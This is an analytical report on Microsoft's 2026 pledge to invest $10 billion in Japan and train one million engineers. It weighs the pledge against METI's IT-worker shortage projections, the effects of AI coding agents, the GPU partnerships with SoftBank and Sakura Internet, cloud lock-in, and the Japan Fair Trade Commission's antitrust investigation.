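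Training could help by raising each engineer's output, which is as useful as adding engineers, but the gap is large compared with the programme. If training let a million engineers do 3 percent more work, about what recent surveys of AI users suggest, the gain would equal 30,000 extra workers, or less than 1 percent of the 3.39 million gap. A gain of 20 percent would equal 200,000 workers, or about 6 percent. To close the gap on their own, the million engineers would each have to do the work of 4.4 engineers.

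METI may also have counted some of this benefit already. Its growth scenario assumes some retraining and greater use of AI, so the 3.39 million is the shortage that remains after those improvements. Microsoft's courses could be part of the retraining METI assumed. If so, the shortage would be worse without them, but subtracting their full effect from METI's figure would count some of the benefit twice.

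The training is also due to finish in 2030, ten years before the projected shortage. Mizuho's consultants expected about 26 percent of IT workers to be 50 or older in 2025, and everyone in that group will be at least 65 by 2040. If Microsoft's trainees have a similar age profile, roughly a quarter of them will have reached the usual retirement age by then. Their employers may still benefit from the training in the meantime.

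New entrants would do more to reduce the shortage METI projects. About 50,000 people with degrees or similar qualifications went into IT jobs in fiscal year 2023, according to Mizuho Bank. A programme that persuaded another 10,000 a year to join them would add 140,000 engineers between 2026 and 2040, if they stayed in the field.

Office workers may be an even better source. METI projects a surplus of 1.63 million humanities and social science graduates in clerical jobs in 2040, and a shortage of 1.35 million people with the same kind of education in AI and robotics jobs. A clerk at a parts maker who learned to run its AI systems would reduce both the surplus and the shortage.

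This is awkward for the engineer programme because the narrower version of Microsoft's target excludes clerks. The introductory courses for Denki Rengo's members reach some of them, but learning to summarise meetings with AI does not qualify a clerk to work as an engineer. To change occupation, clerks would need much longer training and an employer willing to offer them a different job afterwards.

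METI has not determined what that training should contain. It noted that it had projected shortages by occupation and still needed to find out which skills employers would want. The projection can therefore support training more people for these jobs, but it does not show that they need to know Azure.

### Will demand last as AI writes more code?

Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. METI's estimate of what AI can do is older than these tools. RIETI surveyed scientists and engineers in autumn 2024 and received 13 usable replies, according to Kyoji Fukao's *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計* (2025).

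The experts rated how well AI and robots could perform on 53 measures, covering skills, abilities and features of the work, in 2024, 2030 and 2040. RIETI compared their answers with the level each occupation requires and gave each occupation a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means machines could do all of the work. System designers scored 0.10 for 2024, 0.41 for 2030 and 0.77 for 2040. Mechanical engineers scored slightly higher for each year, reaching 0.89 for 2040, and general office clerks reached 0.99.

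RIETI then assumed that companies would adopt each technology eight years after it became worthwhile for a firm with about 500 employees. Under this assumption, an AI tool that began to pay for itself in 2026 would have no effect until 2034. That delay is sensible for a robot that needs a redesigned factory, but it looks far too long for coding assistants. Nearly all of Japan's largest listed companies already use AI assistants or agents in some form, though smaller firms may take longer.

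By contrast, Takuya Hoshino (2026), an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, estimated in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* that software-based AI would leave Japan with about 720,000 more IT engineers than it needs by 2050. The surplus includes 380,000 system designers and consultants, and 200,000 people who write software.

Fukao and Hoshino both used the government's occupational database, but system designers have one of the lowest automation scores on Fukao's list and rank twelfth among the jobs Hoshino considers easiest for software AI to replace. Fukao treated a job as safer if it required a high level of skill, while Hoshino treated it as less safe if it consisted mainly of text and data that a computer can process. Programming is highly skilled and entirely digital, so Fukao's method lowers its estimated risk and Hoshino's raises it.

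Progress since 2024 favours Hoshino's view of programming, because AI has advanced fastest on this kind of work. That progress does not confirm the size of the surplus, which also depends on demand. Hoshino assumed that demand in most industries, apart from construction, medicine and care, would grow by only 0.2 percent a year, and left out any new work that AI might create. METI assumed an investment boom, so much of the disagreement about engineers is about how much software Japan will want.

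Mizuho's consultants based the 790,000 estimate on the number of IT workers Japan would need, which they calculated by dividing the amount of IT work by the amount each worker can do. In the high scenario, the market grows by 67 percent between 2018 and 2030 while productivity rises by 0.7 percent a year, which leaves Japan 787,000 workers short. If productivity doubled over those twelve years instead, Japan would need about 1.04 million IT workers and have 1.13 million, a surplus of about 90,000. In the middle scenario, a 52 percent rise in productivity would close the gap.

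A gain of that size is quite possible with today's coding agents for some kinds of programming. But the model has a serious weakness, because it treats the amount of work as fixed. When software becomes cheaper, customers usually order more of it. A small haulage company that could never afford a scheduling system might buy one at a third of the price. If engineers become twice as productive, their jobs are safe as long as customers want at least twice as much software.

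In June 2026, METI considered what would happen if generative AI and robots improved faster than its main projection assumes. The need for clerical workers would fall further, from 10.4 million to 6.8 million, but the need for AI and robotics workers "may" rise even more, presumably because somebody has to choose, install and supervise the new machines. METI gave no figure for that rise.

That is reasonable for the next few years, particularly in Japan, where many companies have old systems to replace and few technical staff. It is less certain for 2040, because AI could also take over part of the installing and supervising. Requirements analysis, or working out what a system has to do, is a large part of a system engineer's job, and METI itself lists it among the office tasks that AI can most readily replace.

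There is little sign so far that Japanese engineers are losing their jobs to AI. Iwatsuki found no change in jobs at the information and communications company, for example. One might expect this at an early stage, when companies use AI to catch up on delayed projects before they reconsider how many people to hire.

The most exposed engineers are probably those who turn detailed specifications into code, which is common work at the integrators' subcontractors. Prospects are better for engineers who understand a factory's machines, can tell when an agent's output is wrong and can persuade the mechanics to use the agent. Microsoft's courses on building and testing agents are closer to that work than courses on writing code faster. But Fukao wrote in December 2025 that it was still unclear what kinds of AI specialists companies would need, or which kinds would survive, and AI has advanced considerably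 since then.

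## How the training is tied to the infrastructure spending

The largest part of Microsoft's $10 billion will pay for computers rather than training. Microsoft announced the two as one plan, but they may have little to do with each other in practice. They could share a budget, business partners, products or a political purpose, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these ties than for others.

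### One budget without a published split

Smith told Bloomberg and the Japanese broadcaster TBS that the biggest outlay would go to expanding cloud capacity and building new data centres, according to The Star's *Microsoft commits US$10bil to Japan AI* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story. That remark is the closest thing to a breakdown of the $10 billion. "Biggest" could mean 40 percent or 99 percent, but the higher end is more likely because data centres are so expensive. That would leave a small remainder for the training, the cybersecurity work and the research grants.

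Microsoft has been inconsistent about whether its investment totals include training. In its April announcement, Microsoft described its $2.9 billion investment from 2024 as spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, and listed the promise to train three million people separately. In the Japanese version of its Denki Rengo case study, Microsoft said the same $2.9 billion covered both infrastructure and training. The new budget may therefore have no precise figure for training either.

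The training may also continue after the investment plan ends in 2029. Microsoft wrote that it would train the million people "by 2030", although Bloomberg reported "through 2029", which would mean that both end together. If the programme runs at a steady pace to the end of 2030, about 210,000 people, or a fifth of the target, would train after the investment plan had ended. Microsoft could easily pay for their training from its ordinary budget, but it has not said that it will.

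As an illustration, if 1 percent of the $10 billion went to training, that would be $100 million, or $100 for each of the million people. The table shows what different shares would buy at the course and exam prices given earlier, using Microsoft's exchange rate of ¥160 to the dollar.

| Share of the $10 billion (hypothetical) | Amount per person | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $10 | Access to online lessons that already exist |
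| 1 percent | $100 | One GitHub Copilot exam at the US price |
| 4.5 percent | $450 | Trainocate's beginner's course in AI |
| 19 percent | $1,900 | Trainocate's four-day course on AI applications and agents |

A budget of $100 per person would pay for everyone to take an exam, with $1 each left for teaching. The same total would send about 52,000 people on the four-day course, with nothing left for the other 948,000. A small budget would not make the pledge meaningless, because Microsoft has already written many of the lessons and each additional online reader costs it almost nothing.

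Employers may pay more for the training than Microsoft does. If all one million people each spent 28 working hours on a course, and an hour of their time cost ¥3,000, the total would be ¥84 billion, or about $525 million. Microsoft's $10 billion would not include this cost.

### Who is in both plans

Of the six Japanese companies involved, only SoftBank is in both the computing and the training plans. Microsoft has not said that the people SoftBank trains will work with SoftBank's GPUs.

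The partners' ordinary business with Microsoft is a stronger connection. Fujitsu (2025) advertises its Azure service as one of the largest in Japan and runs a help desk for customers who use it. SoftBank resells Microsoft software, including email and security subscriptions on its November 2025 price list. Both companies need staff who understand what they sell, so they would have a reason to train them even if the GPU arrangements failed.

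### Reaching Japanese GPUs through Azure

A company that makes inspection robots might want to train an AI model on video of its production lines. The video could reveal trade secrets, so the company wants to keep it in Japan, on machines run by a Japanese operator. It also wants to keep using Azure, which its engineers already know.

In a joint release on the day of Smith's visit, Microsoft and Sakura Internet outlined how this might work. The robot maker would keep its model and other data in Japan. Its engineers would work in Azure, which would supply the applications, the screens they use, the management functions and related services. Sakura's GPUs, in its Japanese data centres, would do the heavy calculations. SoftBank's president, Miyakawa, described a similar arrangement, in which customers would use SoftBank's AI computing platform from within Azure.

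Sakura and Microsoft had only begun to consider developing this service together. They warned that its form and technical specifications could change, and Sakura's chief executive, Kunihiro Tanaka, spoke of "exploring the potential" to offer it. Sakura's shares jumped 20 percent on the news, and SoftBank's rose 1.6 percent, The Star reported.

Data residency is the main selling point. Kim reported that companies and government agencies could use Azure while keeping sensitive data in Japan. A hospital or a defence supplier may be unable to use a cloud service otherwise.

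Storing data in Japan does not necessarily put it beyond the reach of US authorities, who can use the 2018 CLOUD Act to make American companies hand over data they control, even if it is held abroad. Sakura, a Japanese company, would own the machines, which should reduce that risk. But Microsoft would run the software customers use to manage their work, so the remaining risk would depend largely on what that software can read and who holds the encryption keys. The two companies have not published those details.

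Keeping data in Japan also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. A large Microsoft outage hit the Japanese government in November 2026, according to *Japan Govt Hit by Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026). If the robot maker could reach Sakura's GPUs only through Azure, an Azure outage could stop its work even if all of Sakura's machines were running normally.

### What the partners have sold since April 2026

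Neither SoftBank nor Sakura is known to have started renting GPUs to customers through Azure. Both have been busy selling computing power themselves.

On 25 May, SoftBank opened a trial version of its own GPU cloud and planned a full launch for October (SoftBank, 2026). Customers can train and run AI models on Nvidia's GB200 chips in SoftBank's Japanese data centres, according to W.Media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026). The service offers much of what Microsoft had promised through Azure, including keeping data in Japan.

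SoftBank was planning to rent out this kind of computing before Microsoft's announcement. In December 2025, it said it would offer its AI computing platform, which uses the same type of Nvidia hardware, to companies and research institutions in Japan (SoftBank, 2025). It linked the project to the Economic Security Promotion Act, a Japanese law that supports critical technologies and supplies. Microsoft may therefore be adding a new way to access SoftBank's machines rather than paying for more of them. How much of the $10 billion, if any, will go to either partner is unknown.

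Ten days after Smith's visit, Sakura received a large order for generative AI computing from a national institution, which it announced in *Notice Regarding Receipt of a Large-Scale Order for Generative AI* (2026). The order included clusters of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Sakura has since launched a service that runs a company's own AI models on dedicated machines and handles monitoring and repairs, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet launches dedicated generative AI platform for enterprises*.

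These sales show that customers can get GPUs in Japan without going through Microsoft, though they do not mean that the Azure arrangement has failed. Connecting two companies' billing, security and management systems takes time, and eight months is not long for a product the companies had only started to discuss. Because customers have an alternative, the Azure version will have to offer something more, such as tools that engineers already know. That would make the training useful to Microsoft even where another company owned the computers.

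### Would the trainees use the new computers?

All five products in the courses run on Microsoft's cloud, so engineers who use what they learn will increase demand for computing. This is the strongest link between the training and the infrastructure, though it applies mostly to Microsoft's own data centres.

The courses are less closely tied to SoftBank's and Sakura's GPUs. They mostly teach people to build applications with existing models, while many of the customers Microsoft expects for the GPUs, such as robot makers and developers of Japanese language models, will want to train their own.

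Some application developers would still benefit. A bank might run a confidential model on Sakura's GPUs and have its programmers use Azure to connect the model to the bank's other software. They would need to know Azure but not Sakura's own system.

There is a reasonable case for paying for computers and courses together. GPUs lose value as newer chips appear, whether or not anyone rents them. A small manufacturer cannot make much use of them if nobody at the company or its supplier knows how. Training could bring in customers who would otherwise wait for years. Japan would also benefit if the manufacturer used the computers to catch faulty parts earlier, however much Microsoft earned.

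Smith told Bloomberg and TBS that Microsoft builds its data centres "on the basis of clear demand." That weakens one part of this case. If customers are already waiting, Microsoft does not need a million trainees to create demand. It might need them later, because a few large companies could account for most of today's demand, and the data centres will still be there when those companies' needs change.

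Some invented numbers illustrate the commercial appeal. If one trainee in a hundred started a project that spent $1,000 a month on Azure, Microsoft would take in $120 million a year from 10,000 projects. That is more than the training budget in the 1 percent illustration. Some of those customers would have chosen Azure anyway, and only part of the revenue would be profit, but the courses would not need to change many decisions to pay for themselves.

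### A shared political purpose

Microsoft tied every part of the plan to the government's aims of growth and economic security. It also quoted Tsusaka, who linked the investments in people and technology to the "strong economy" that Takaichi had called for in a policy address.

These statements clearly show how Microsoft wanted the government to see the plan, but they are much weaker evidence of why it chose to train one million engineers, since a company seeking political support would describe almost any large investment this way. In the interview, Smith gave a more commercial reason for moving quickly on infrastructure, saying that acting too slowly would mean either losing market share to competitors or holding Japan back.

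The training fits the aim of growth better than the aim of economic security. More capable engineers should help companies grow whichever cloud they use. But economic security partly means not relying too heavily on one foreign supplier, and training a million engineers on an American company's products could increase that reliance.

### Training as a way to win customers

People tend to recommend tools they know. An engineer who has spent four days learning Foundry will probably suggest it for the next project, even if another service would be cheaper. Once the project is running, the client has a reason to stay with Foundry, because moving to another service would take work.

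Training adds to the cost of leaving Azure. In a hypothetical case, a factory pays ¥500,000 a month to run its agents on Azure, and a rival offers the same service for ¥400,000. An engineer would need two months to rebuild the parts that depend on Azure, at a cost of ¥2 million, so the move would pay for itself in 20 months. If four engineers also had to take a course on the rival's platform, at the ¥308,000 Trainocate charges for the AI-103 course, the move would take about 32 months to pay for itself.

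Many companies would not switch for a saving that far off. Coding agents should make the rebuilding cheaper, but people would still have to learn how the new system handles permissions and failures. Retraining could then become a larger share of the cost of switching.

Engineers learn something useful from the courses, and any company that teaches people to use its products hopes they will keep using them. The concern is about scale, because Microsoft wants to train a number of people equal to 80 percent of the IT engineers in Japan's 2020 census, and the companies helping it advise much of the country on which systems to buy.

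### Japan's antitrust investigation

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the country's competition regulator, was already examining whether Microsoft makes it hard to use other clouds. It inspected Microsoft Japan's premises in February 2026, as Jiji Press' *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction* reported. Informed sources told the agency that Microsoft Japan was under suspicion of three things:

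- telling corporate customers that they would have problems if they used a cloud other than Azure
- making Microsoft 365, its office software, unavailable on other clouds
- charging more for Microsoft 365 to customers who used clouds such as Amazon's or Google's

On 4 March, a month before Smith's visit, the JFTC announced an investigation of Microsoft, Microsoft Japan and an Irish subsidiary. The software involved includes Windows Server, the database SQL Server, Microsoft 365 and the programming tool Visual Studio, according to GRC Report's *Japan Opens Antitrust Investigation Into Microsoft Over Cloud Licensing Practices*. The JFTC stressed that the investigation was at an early stage and that it had not determined whether Microsoft had broken the law. It also asked other businesses for information and comments, according to MLex's *Japan watchdog calls for input on Microsoft cloud, software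 practices* (2026). No later decision in the case was found.

The commission had examined cloud services before this case, publishing a study of the market in June 2022 based on interviews with cloud providers and other businesses. In a paper for the OECD, Japan noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were gaining share in the market for rented computing and development platforms. MLex's *Japan Microsoft probe follows cloud concerns identified in 2022 JFTC report* described the new investigation as a shift from studying such concerns to testing them through enforcement.

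The JFTC's investigation concerns licences, and nothing published about it mentions courses. But both can affect how hard it is for a company to leave Azure. If the suspicions are correct, licence terms make it more expensive to run Microsoft's software elsewhere, and having engineers who know only Azure also slows the move. If the JFTC clears Microsoft, the training will still favour Azure, but customers who want to leave will face a smaller obstacle.

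Regulators elsewhere have similar worries. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is concerned that Microsoft makes it too difficult for customers to switch services. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow closer regulation. A decision is due in 2027, and cloud licensing is among the subjects the CMA may examine further, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* that the two companies could become "gatekeepers" in the European Union, a status that gives large platforms extra legal duties. Neither process establishes anything about Microsoft's conduct in Japan.

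### Can engineers and customers still choose?

Many of the skills in the courses work on any platform, so a developer who has learned to call a model through an API could also use Sakura's new service for companies' own models. This is a good argument against the claim that the training is only advertising. It does less to address the worry about switching costs, because some skills, such as configuring security settings, don't transfer.

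Engineers can also train with Microsoft's competitors. Amazon, Google and Oracle run certification programmes for their own clouds, and Sakura Internet lists its own cloud exam on its website. These programmes protect customers only if enough engineers take them. An integrator with 500 Azure specialists and five engineers who know Sakura's cloud will probably propose Azure for most projects.

Customers have alternatives to Azure, including some sold by Microsoft's partners. In April 2026, less than two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, SoftBank (2026) said it would offer generative AI services on a cloud built with Oracle's technology. The services use Sarashina, a Japanese language model from a company in the SoftBank group, and are aimed at businesses and local governments that want control over their data. SoftBank can therefore train engineers on Azure and still sell clients services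 that run on another cloud.

Smaller integrators are also adding choices. Alps System Integration now designs, installs and maintains systems on Sakura's cloud, according to Telecompaper's *Alsi and Sakura Internet partner to expand public cloud services*. Its intended customers include schools and local governments that must store data in Japan.

The Japanese government is also trying domestic suppliers. According to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, the government planned to test language models from five Japanese companies in a trial of its own AI system. The trial would also use Sakura's cloud, the only domestically developed service approved for the shared Government Cloud. Having the government as a large customer gives engineers a reason to learn Sakura's system even if Microsoft's courses are free.

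These alternatives are most useful to clients who can compare them. A city office with no programmers will often accept its integrator's recommendation, which will be something the integrator's engineers can build. Microsoft and the five companies could make that choice fairer by adding an exercise in which trainees move a small application from Azure to another cloud. The trainees would learn which parts move easily and could tell the city office, before it signed a contract, how much it would cost to leave Azure.
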